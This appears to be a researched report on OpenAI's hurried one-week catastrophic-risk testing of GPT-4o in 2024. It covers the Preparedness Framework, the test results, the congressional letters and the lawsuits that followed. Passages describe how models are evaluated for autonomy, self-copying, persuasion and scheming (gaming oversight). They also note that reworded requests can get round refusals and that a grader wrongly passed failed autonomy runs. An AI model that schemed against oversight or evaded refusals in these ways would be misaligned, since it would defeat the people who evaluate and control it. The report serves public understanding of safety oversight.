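# OpenAI insiders' 2024 accounts of rushed GPT-4o safety testing

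## What OpenAI had promised to test before a launch

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI tested its new model GPT-4o for catastrophic risk in a single week, and launched it in May. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in an article published on 12 July 2024, that some of the safety staff had felt pressure to hurry so that the company could keep its launch date. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Whether a week was too short depends partly on what OpenAI had promised to the White House in July 2023 and in the rules it wrote for itself that December.

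GPT-4o (the "o" stands for "omni") takes in text, images, sound and video and can answer in text, images or speech. ChatGPT's earlier voice feature used three models in sequence, to transcribe speech, compose a reply and read it out. OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single neural network to do all of this. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), the announcement of 13 May, reported that the model matched its predecessor GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code and did better with other languages, images and sound. That day OpenAI released only text and image input with text output, and held back the speech features for more safety work.

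### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft) agreed to voluntary pledges. According to the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they would test their systems internally and externally before release, with independent experts carrying out some of the tests.

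The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of eight commitments, two of which bear on GPT-4o. In one, the companies agreed to red teaming, which means having people try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. They agreed to pay particular attention to whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain, helps people find and exploit software flaws, can control physical systems, can copy itself, or causes social harm such as discrimination. In the other, they agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety tests and their results.

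Neither pledge sets a number of days, a list of required tests or a deadline for the report. (OpenAI published its report on GPT-4o, the system card, 87 days after the launch.) OpenAI treated the pledge to test as applying to GPT-4o. It cited the commitments in the launch announcement, and its spokesperson told the Post that it had tested extensively to comply with them. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than the industry's frontier, with GPT-4 among the examples. One could therefore argue that GPT-4o fell outside them, since it only matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text, but OpenAI didn't argue this.

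### The Preparedness Framework

The more specific promises are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a 27-page document dated 18 December 2023 that the company replaced in 2025. It covers only catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. Another part of the company handled racial bias and ordinary misinformation.

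OpenAI chose four categories to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN for short); persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, acquire resources and eventually copy or improve itself without human help. In each category a model gets a risk rating of low, medium, high or critical. Low means that there is no significant problem yet. Critical is the top of the scale, and in CBRN it includes a model whose help would enable anyone at all to create a known threat. For a launch, the line that matters runs between medium and high:

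| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example with a more than twofold saving of time | Develops high-value exploits against well-defended targets with no human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed strategy |
| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or someone with an introductory biology course to create a threat |
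| Persuasion | Produces content about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper | Produces content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, such as a rented server, or does well-specified coding tasks on a small codebase | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |

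OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to revise them. Some look much easier to test than others. Testers can time a hacker with and without a model's help, but it is hard to see what experiment would show that a chatbot had become a "country-wide change agent", a phrase OpenAI didn't define.

Each category gets two ratings, one before mitigation and one after. A mitigation is a measure that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or removing dangerous material from its training data. For the first rating, testers try to bring out the worst the model can do without safeguards, using tailored prompts and versions of the model that they have trained further for the particular misuse. They then run the same tests on the model with its safeguards, again looking for the worst known case. OpenAI uses the first rating to decide how tightly to guard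 the model against theft and the second to decide whether it can be released.

The rules allow OpenAI to release a model only if it rates medium or below after mitigation. OpenAI may continue developing a model that still rates high, but if the model still rates critical, the only development allowed is work that makes it safer.

A model has four ratings after mitigation, though, and the rule refers to a single rating. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that the overall rating is the highest in any category, and attributes this to the framework. The framework doesn't put it in those words, but it contains a set of triggers that apply as soon as "any" category reaches a given level, which has the same effect in practice.

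Take an invented model that rates high in cybersecurity before mitigation, medium in persuasion, and low in CBRN and autonomy. Its overall rating is high, so OpenAI must tighten security around it and can't release it yet. The company then trains it to refuse requests for help with attacks, and the testers run the cybersecurity tests again. If that rating drops to medium, the overall rating after mitigation is medium and the launch may go ahead. But suppose the testers find that rewording the requests gets round the refusals. Cybersecurity stays at high, and the three better ratings can't make up for it. (GPT-4o was an easier case: OpenAI rated it medium overall, on account of persuasion alone.)

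OpenAI noted that restricting a release to trusted parties might count as a mitigation, so the rule might still allow a model too dangerous for the public to be released to selected customers.

### Who decides

On paper, the Preparedness team designs and runs the tests, keeps a scorecard of the ratings and reports monthly. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, weighs the evidence. Its chair forwards the case, with proposed next steps, to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the decision. The board of directors automatically receives the documents and can reverse the decision.

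OpenAI's leaders hold most of the power. They appoint the advisory group's members and chair in consultation with the board. OpenAI said they can also make decisions without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board's power to reverse a decision is a real check, but OpenAI did not require the board to review a launch beforehand, so the leaders' decision stands unless the directors act.

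Aleksander Madry gave the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* in December 2023 as head of the new team. He said he expected the advisory group to include people from product and research as well as from the safety teams. An audience member objected that a group made up entirely of OpenAI employees had a clear selection bias. Madry replied that the group was meant to guide internal governance and that outside input would come through other routes, but he agreed that groupthink was a danger.

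OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its tests, at a frequency set by the advisory group or when OpenAI's leaders or board asked. The Post's description of the framework was somewhat firmer than the text. It said the framework called for evaluators such as biologists with doctorates, and for third-party auditors, where the risk was high enough. Neither was a fixed requirement for any particular launch. The biologists come from a sample scorecard that OpenAI labelled as purely illustrative, and the link between auditors and high risk comes from two example scenarios at the back.

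### No minimum time

OpenAI's framework set no minimum time for testing a finished model or for the Safety Advisory Group to study the results. The Preparedness team was to test "as often as needed" to catch any non-trivial change in what a model can do, before, during and after training, including every time effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. The monthly report had a regular date, but the group's chair, OpenAI's leaders or the board could change it. OpenAI also planned safety drills, rehearsals for a fast-moving emergency, at least once a year.

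OpenAI's written framework set no minimum length for testing, so a week of tests did not by itself violate it.

This defence of the company is weaker than it sounds, because the framework sets standards of thoroughness that take time to meet. Testers have to look for the worst known case, using specially trained versions of the model, and then repeat the tests with the safeguards in place. On this reading, a week is enough if the team can do all of that, and the length of the tests matters less than what the team got done.

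OpenAI had also anticipated the pressure. One purpose of the safety drills was to learn how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". Madry told his audience that protection against risk had to happen "proactively and not as an afterthought". Seven months later, the Post reported that many employees were dismayed to see the company treat its new protocol as an afterthought.

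### The Preparedness team and the Superalignment team

OpenAI's Preparedness team, set up in October 2023, ran these tests. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes the team's job as measuring the dangerous capabilities of the company's models, starting with those it would build in the near future. The team was separate from the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, and broke up in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the Superalignment team was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and was to have a fifth of the computing power that the company had already secured.

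Madry explained that Superalignment worried about bad AIs harming people, while Preparedness worried about the misuse of AI by bad people. A third team, Safety Systems, worked against abuse of OpenAI's own products. The first two teams' work overlapped somewhat, since model autonomy was also on the Preparedness team's list, and OpenAI named Superalignment in the framework as one of the teams to consult about mitigations.

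Sutskever and Leike both left the week GPT-4o launched. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) quoted Leike's parting complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike led a different team from the one that tested GPT-4o, and one of the specific grievances that Axios reported was about computing resources, so his complaint is not clearly a verdict on those tests. Later that month Fortune (2024) made the teams easier to confuse by describing chief executive Sam Altman as having dismantled "the OpenAI team focused on AI safety", although the Preparedness team was still at work.

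### Dates, December 2023 to August 2024

- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes the first Preparedness Framework.
- Early March 2024: Outside red teamers start work on early versions of GPT-4o, according to OpenAI.
- 13 May 2024: OpenAI announces GPT-4o and begins to release its text and image features.
- 17 May 2024: Axios reports the end of the Superalignment team.
- 28 May 2024: Fortune reports that Altman will lead a new Safety and Security Committee.
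- 4 June 2024: OpenAI employees ask in an open letter for the freedom to warn regulators and the public, as Senator Chuck Grassley later recounted.
- 12 July 2024: The Washington Post reports the one-week test of GPT-4o.
- 22 July 2024: Five senators write to Altman, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024).
- 31 July 2024: OpenAI answers the five senators, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).
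- 1 August 2024: Grassley writes to OpenAI about its non-disclosure agreements.
- 8 August 2024: OpenAI publishes the GPT-4o system card.
- 8 August 2024: News appears of a letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, in The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024).

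## How the GPT-4o tests were run and what they found

Most of the public evidence about the tests comes from two news articles and OpenAI's report. In July 2024, the Washington Post quoted three critics and a representative of the Preparedness team, all anonymous. OpenAI published the results in its system card on 8 August. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), published in Fortune on 1 October, added harsher details from current and former employees, also anonymous.

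### Preparing for a short test

The Preparedness representative told the Post he realized in April that the timing would be tight. He spoke to the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

Because OpenAI had an older version in reserve, it could have kept its launch date even after a bad result. This removes the worry that a fixed date would make people unwilling to report one. But the plan could only help with problems that the testers found before the launch, and it is unclear how thoroughly the team had tested the older version.

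A few weeks before the launch, the team began "dry runs" so that it could start testing as soon as it received the finished model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyze the results would be limited. The representative offered the warning as an example of good preparation, but it also means the committee's review was going to be rushed.

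Critics said that before the tests began, OpenAI invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the model. One complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process."

The invitations are embarrassing, but they are weak evidence about the tests. Under the fallback plan, some version of GPT-4o would probably have launched whatever the testers found, and the Post reported that staff expected the model to pass.

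### The week of tests

The testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. The representative confirmed the one-week timeline to the Post and said it was enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". He said his team was rethinking its whole approach and had told itself, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

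Kahn and colleagues reported that the teams had nine days to assess safety and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date. According to their source, the safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not change. Sources said OpenAI wanted to draw attention from Google's developer conference, due to open on 14 May, by launching the day before. OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

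Some of the differences between the two accounts matter little. Nine calendar days can include seven working days, and the source may have been counting safety work beyond the Preparedness tests. The representative's claim that his team had the full support of top executives is also compatible with Murati's refusal, since a leader can pay for evaluators and agree to a fallback plan while insisting on the date.

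The two accounts conflict on whether the testers finished. The representative said a week was enough to complete the tests. The source in Kahn and colleagues said that the testing was not entirely finished or verified by the launch, and that the safety team had only a preliminary assessment that the model was safe.

OpenAI's web page about GPT-4o later carried a short scorecard, marked as updated on 8 May 2024, that rated the model medium overall. If that date is right, OpenAI had a rating five days before the launch, which favours the company, though the rating could still have been preliminary. The scorecard was not public at the time. A blog post, *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard*, compared archived copies of the page and found that the scorecard first appeared between 24 and 26 July, about two weeks after the Post's article.

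### How far to trust the accounts

The representative, who was defending the tests, confirmed that they took a single week, that the schedule was squeezed and that the Safety Advisory Group had limited time. He had no obvious reason to invent any of that, so the core of the story doesn't depend on the anonymous critics. The party invitations seem to rest on the critics' accounts alone, though Held didn't dispute them in the statement as the Post quoted it.

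The evidence for the Fortune details is weaker. The nine days, the long hours, the plea to Murati and a later finding about persuasion all seem to come from one person. Kahn and colleagues wrote that the Wall Street Journal had already reported aspects of the timeline and that multiple sources had independently confirmed them, but didn't say which aspects. Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) summarizes the Journal's article of 27 September and mentions employees' reports of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing. The three news organizations may have spoken to some of the same people, so their articles shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

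The Post also quoted two former employees by name. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, before these tests, had described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, who complained about the company's safety culture when he left in May, led a different team. Their remarks support the claim that OpenAI hurried its safety work in general, but neither man was a tester that week.

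### What the tests found

The Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o, before mitigation, as low risk in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion. OpenAI's system card gives these main results:

| Category | Rating | What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each | The model completed 19% of high-school tasks, 0% of college tasks and 1% of professional tasks |
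| CBRN | Low | Questions about creating a biological threat, which experts and novices answered with help from the internet or from GPT-4o | OpenAI judged the help too small for a medium rating |
| Persuasion | Borderline medium | Political articles, chatbots, audio clips and spoken conversations | AI text beat human text in 3 of 12 cases; AI speech was less persuasive than human speech |
| Model autonomy | Low | Tasks that a model would need to do in order to copy itself and acquire resources | The model succeeded in 0 of 100 trials |

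In the hacking tasks, the model had to find text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable computer system. OpenAI gave it standard hacking tools and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It often started with a sensible strategy but didn't change it when it didn't work. These results are good evidence that GPT-4o couldn't break into difficult targets alone. However, the framework's medium threshold concerns how much faster a human attacker can work with the model's help, which these tasks don't measure.

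For the biological tests, OpenAI randomly assigned people to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o it had trained not to refuse dangerous questions. The last group matters because a model that refuses to answer can look safer than it is. The system card describes no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests.

The autonomy tasks included setting up an open-source AI model on a rented server so that other programs could use it. GPT-4o completed some of the steps but never the whole task. In a few runs it passed OpenAI's automatic grader, but people who reviewed the runs found that it had failed. In one of these runs, it had started a web server but had not connected an AI model to it.

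The low rating for autonomy is debatable. A model can reach medium by doing well-specified coding tasks on a toy codebase, and GPT-4o solved 19% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, on the first attempt. OpenAI justified the low rating by saying that the model couldn't do such work reliably. A medium rating for autonomy would not have stopped the launch, because the overall rating was already medium.

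OpenAI tested persuasion by measuring how far GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but did better in three cases out of twelve. That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't say whether it counted every case in which the AI's average effect was larger or only statistically clear wins. If it counted every larger average effect, three is a poor score, since an AI as persuasive as the writers would win about six by chance. If it counted only clear wins, three is rather impressive.

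OpenAI tested the voice features on more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. The AI's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. When OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later, the effects were close to zero.

A study with a follow-up after a week can hardly have fitted into a single week of testing, so the system card seems to cover more than the tests the Post described. Those tests were probably what OpenAI called the "final sweep before model launch". OpenAI gave no dates for the individual tests, so readers can't tell from the card which results the company had on 13 May.

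More than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries also tested the model, starting in early March and finishing in late June, after the launch. They concentrated on the risks of speech, which OpenAI had not yet released, so the late finish doesn't mean that OpenAI launched the text features while those features were still being red teamed.

METR and Apollo Research, two independent organizations that test AI models, tested GPT-4o only after its text release, too late to inform the decision to launch it. METR gave the model 86 long, multi-step tasks and found no significant increase in autonomous abilities over GPT-4. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists the report under 7 August 2024, the day before the system card, and notes that METR takes no payment for such work. Apollo looked for the abilities a model would need for scheming, which means gaming the mechanisms people use to oversee it,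 and concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

### Did OpenAI follow its process?

As far as the public evidence goes, OpenAI mostly followed its process. The Preparedness team ran tests, the Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating, and the rating allowed a release. The main doubt is whether the team had finished. If the source in Kahn and colleagues is right, OpenAI launched on a provisional rating, which its framework doesn't mention.

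OpenAI was also slow to publish its risk ratings. The Preparedness Framework provides for a scorecard showing the risk in each category, before and after mitigation. At launch, OpenAI said only that GPT-4o was not above medium risk in any category. The July scorecard gave a single overall rating, and *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard* objected that this was not what the company had committed to publish. OpenAI released the ratings by category on 8 August, and the piece's writer welcomed them but complained that the card gave little detail about the tests.

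Nearly all the evidence that OpenAI complied comes from OpenAI. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, told the Post that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their internal policies.

### Was a week enough?

A week may have been enough to run the tests, but probably not to check the results properly. For example, someone had to go through the autonomy runs that the automatic grader had wrongly passed by hand to learn that the model had failed. The advisory group also had little time to ask for a second look at anything odd.

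TechBriefly (2025), which relayed complaints about "just days" of testing for OpenAI's later models, reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release and discovered concerning capabilities only after two months. GPT-4o's week of testing in May could not have caught a problem that took that long to find.

The staff had good reason to expect GPT-4o to pass. It only matched its predecessor on English text, red teamers had been using early versions since March, and the Preparedness team had already tested one of them. The short test was therefore less dangerous than it would have been for a much more capable model, where the same habit would be a serious problem.

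### Was the persuasion rating right?

After the launch, according to Kahn and colleagues' source, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion and told coworkers that the model might be high risk. A high rating after mitigation would have barred the release. OpenAI replied that a methodological flaw in the later tests had produced the higher ratings, which did not reflect the model's actual risk.

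So the company agrees that later tests produced higher ratings, and disputes only whether those tests were valid. OpenAI also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. That is weak evidence on persuasion, because if a chatbot talks someone into believing a conspiracy theory, there may be no incident to report.

The Fortune account leaves out whether the researcher tested GPT-4o with or without its safeguards, which could settle much of the matter. If the high rating applied only to the model without safeguards, it would not by itself have barred the release. If it applied to the model people were using, OpenAI had launched a model that its own rules would have held back, and the fallback plan could no longer help.

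To decide who was right, an outsider would need the data and methods from the later tests and a description of the flaw. Repeating the tests with the flaw corrected, on the version OpenAI launched in May 2024, would be better still. Knowing what score counts as high would also help. OpenAI set its thresholds before the persuasion tests, which is good practice, but the system card doesn't give the numbers. The framework gives only the phrase "country-wide change agent".

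Later research by outsiders shows how much such a rating depends on the method. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. A researcher who pushed GPT-4o harder than the original testers did could therefore have got a higher score without making a mistake, and the framework told testers to look for the worst case.

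Results also depend on which human-made message a model is compared with. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which reports an experiment with 5,267 people, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than 30-to-60-second campaign advertisements. But in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, were more persuasive on immigration than a video of a human advocate.

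Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made the toughest comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They had AI models and people argue for British policies in text chats, and measured how far the other person's agreement moved on a scale of 0 to 100. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. The framework gives a conversation with a randomly assigned person as one example of medium persuasiveness, so these systems were well above that level. ChatGPT-4o was one of six models used across three studies of political attitudes. The other five are newer than the GPT-4o that OpenAI launched in May 2024, so the AI's lead can't simply be credited to that model.

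When Hackenburg and colleagues also limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests that it had been winning by supplying more information. If GPT-4o had the same strength, a test that relied mainly on articles would have missed some of it, although OpenAI did test chatbots too.

This evidence makes it plausible that OpenAI's original tests underestimated how persuasive GPT-4o could be in conversation, but it doesn't establish that the model was high risk. After OpenAI downgraded persuasion in its rules, an AI safety researcher from outside the company told Fortune (2025) that the risk of persuasion is difficult to evaluate before a model is released.

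## What Congress and the courts asked, and what OpenAI answered

Within four weeks of the Washington Post's article of 12 July 2024, members of Congress sent Sam Altman three letters about safety at OpenAI. In the first two, they mostly asked how OpenAI treated employees who raised concerns and whether it was keeping its other promises, and very little about the GPT-4o tests.

### The three letters

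Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four colleagues wrote first, on 22 July. Senator Schatz's office (2024) published their twelve questions, none of which mentions GPT-4o. The senators cited the Post's article only in footnotes, once among five news reports that had prompted the letter and again at question 7, where they asked whether OpenAI allowed independent experts to test its systems before release.

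The senators also asked a few related questions, including whether outside experts would have a place in testing and governance, whether government agencies could test OpenAI's next foundation model before release, and how OpenAI planned to meet its White House commitments. OpenAI could have described the week of testing in May when answering the last question, but it didn't have to, because the senators had asked about its plans. The remaining questions were about computing power, employment terms, the theft of models and monitoring after release.

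Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa wrote to OpenAI on 1 August to ask what it had changed in its employment and exit agreements, how many times since 2023 employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) it had faced. He cited the GPT-4o tests as a reason to protect whistleblowers, but asked nothing about the tests themselves.

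Grassley also got part of the story wrong when he wrote that the Post had quoted "multiple employees admitting" that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols. In the Post's article, both words came from the Preparedness representative, who admitted to "squeezed" but denied that the team had "skirted" on the tests.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked about GPT-4o most directly. In question 4 of their 8 August letter, they asked whether OpenAI had changed its safety reviews after the compressed testing of GPT-4o and after a 2022 trial in India (Senator Warren's office, 2024). In that trial, Microsoft put the unreleased GPT-4 into a version of its Bing search engine before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft first denied this and later admitted it.

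Warren and Trahan asked for a detailed account of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols. They also wanted a flowchart of the review process, showing who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule them.

GPT-4o did go through a review, though a hurried one, unlike the trial in India, which went ahead without an approval, so OpenAI could have left it off an honest list of bypassed reviews. The flowchart would have been more useful because it would have shown whether anyone on the safety staff had the power to delay the launch. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever sent the list or the flowchart.

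Warren and Trahan also argued that Altman's investments might give him a motive to release products quickly. He reportedly held investments worth at least $2.8 billion, some of them in companies that did business with OpenAI. For example, he had put more than $1 million into Rain AI, a chip developer, and OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. Warren and Trahan didn't connect any investment to the date of the GPT-4o launch, and the reported wish to get ahead of Google would be enough to explain that date.

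### OpenAI's reply

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered Schatz and his colleagues on 31 July, nearly two weeks before their deadline. NDTV (2024) and Press Herald reported some of his answers, and Warren and Trahan quoted others a week later.

| Subject | What the senators asked | What OpenAI replied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of computing power | Will OpenAI honour its pledge? | Yes, over multiple years | NDTV |
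| Non-disparagement terms | Will OpenAI stop enforcing them? | Yes, except where the company and the employee had both agreed not to disparage each other | NDTV |
| Integrity Line | How can employees raise concerns? | Through an anonymous line, introduced in March 2024, among other means | Senator Warren's office |
| Deployment Safety Board | No question about this board | The board will approve releases of models above "a certain capability threshold" | Senator Warren's office |
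| Outside testing | Can independent experts test models before release? | OpenAI had consulted more than 100 outside experts on GPT-4o's risks | Press Herald |
| Early access for the US AI Safety Institute | Can government agencies test the next foundation model before release? | OpenAI was "moving towards an agreement" with the institute | Senator Warren's office |

The answer about outside experts is the most relevant to GPT-4o. OpenAI was presumably counting its outside red teamers, but their work doesn't help show whether the Preparedness team had enough time in May.

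The Preparedness Framework gave the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive roles in a release, but gave none to the Deployment Safety Board. Warren and Trahan asked what the board's threshold was and how it reached decisions. Without those answers, it is hard to tell whether GPT-4o needed the board's approval.

Altman wrote on X that early access for the US AI Safety Institute would help to "push forward the science of AI evaluations". Warren and Trahan asked whether the agreement would also let the institute delay or halt a release. The institute announced the agreement on 29 August 2024. It gave the institute access to major new OpenAI models before and after their release, and provided for joint research on the models' abilities and risks and feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement included no power to delay or halt a release, so if OpenAI had rushed another launch,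 government testers could have warned the company, but OpenAI would still have set the date.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, complained that Kwon had ignored all the important questions and written about loosely related safety work instead. The three he cared about most, none of which concerned the GPT-4o tests, were whether OpenAI would drop other terms that could punish critics, whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity, and whether the government could test the next model. He was a little hard on OpenAI over the last question, which the company did answer, though without making a commitment.

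### The 20% pledge

When OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to that share. Half a dozen sources familiar with its work told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and that Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

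OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be provided by July 2027. If it had secured 100 units by the first date, it owed 20 units in total, however much more it bought later. It could provide 5 units a year, or almost nothing for three years and the rest in the fourth. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team which it meant. Schatz and his colleagues asked about "20 percent of its computing resources", a larger promise than the one OpenAI had made. Altman blurred the difference further by writing on X of "at least 20% of the computing resources".

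Kwon also told the senators that OpenAI had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company. Stein-Perlman at first accused OpenAI of gaslighting, because he and others had understood the computing power to be for the Superalignment team. He then corrected himself, because OpenAI had pledged it to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI and had said it expected many teams to contribute. He still thought OpenAI had broken the spirit of the promise by giving the team neither the computing power nor a plan for when it would come.

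With that correction, OpenAI is right that it never promised the whole amount to one team. But it had promised the computing power for a particular problem, and Altman's phrase "safety efforts across the entire company" is much broader. On his reading, even the computing power OpenAI spent on testing GPT-4o could count towards the 20%, which the original wording probably didn't allow, since those tests were about the risks of a current model.

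### The exit agreements and the SEC complaint

Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Kahn reported that anyone who broke it, or even acknowledged that the clause existed, could lose the equity they had already earned. So could anyone who refused to sign. After Vox revealed the terms, Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's equity.

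On 1 July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC about a complaint they had filed with the agency. In the passages Senator Warren's office published, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the agreements made employees give up the payments Congress had created to reward whistleblowers. The outcome of the complaint is unclear.

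OpenAI replied that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees in May, and that its policy protected their right to go to any government agency. Warren and Trahan followed up by asking which would govern if the employee handbook and a signed agreement conflicted. According to Press Herald, a spokesperson for Grassley said OpenAI had not yet given his staff the agreements they requested in July.

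OpenAI was a private company, so employees usually had to wait for organized sales, called tender offers, to sell their shares. Schatz and the other senators also asked OpenAI to give up the ability to exclude critics from these sales. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI had merely repeated that it would not cancel anyone's equity. Former employees still have a reason to keep quiet if they can keep their shares but may not be able to sell them.

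This affects how much the public can learn about the GPT-4o tests. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity. The Post's critics may have had similar fears, even though OpenAI had dropped the worst terms before the article appeared.

### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their teenage son, who had used ChatGPT. In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, they allege that Altman moved up the GPT-4o launch to beat Google. They say OpenAI "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week, according to reports" to meet the new date, and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who demanded more time for red teaming.

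The 2024 reporting supports the single week and the race with Google, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI had originally planned months of tests.

The claim about Altman has the least support. The Raines give no source for it, and Kahn and colleagues reported in October 2024 that it was Murati who refused to move the date. She reported to Altman, so he may have been behind her refusal, but that would need evidence.

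Later plaintiffs have repeated these claims with less caution. In *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, a suit from June 2026, Kristie Carrier's lawyers assert both the shortened tests and the overruling without the qualifier "according to reports". Fortune (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued on 1 June 2026 and called his case the first by a state against OpenAI and Altman. The passages quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* refer to "the months of testing required", where the Raines had said "planned", although OpenAI's framework didn't require months of testing. The three suits are too similar to count as separate confirmations.

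A bigger difficulty in using the 2024 reporting in these cases is that the Preparedness team tested for catastrophic risks, not for how GPT-4o would respond to a user in distress. Even the persuasion tests were about political opinions. Another month of the same tests could easily have missed the harms the families allege.

The Raines allege that the rush also cut short OpenAI's work on its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, and left the spec with contradictory instructions about self-harm. This would connect the launch date to their case much more directly than the catastrophic-risk tests do, but again they cite no source.

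The Raines make a better argument about the type of testing. OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5 included scores for GPT-4o. In a category covering self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers gave it a single harmful request and 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with single requests. That is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI published these figures 15 months after the launch, and the longer conversations may also have contained harder requests. If they are right, the main problem was the choice of test, and more time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to test longer conversations.

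OpenAI first responded on the day of the suit. It expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’*. It acknowledged that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations and said it was trying to fix this. It also denied that its goal was to hold people's attention. In its formal answer to the court in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for the death and argued that the teenager had misused ChatGPT, contrary to its terms of use. A court could accept that defence without deciding whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4o properly.

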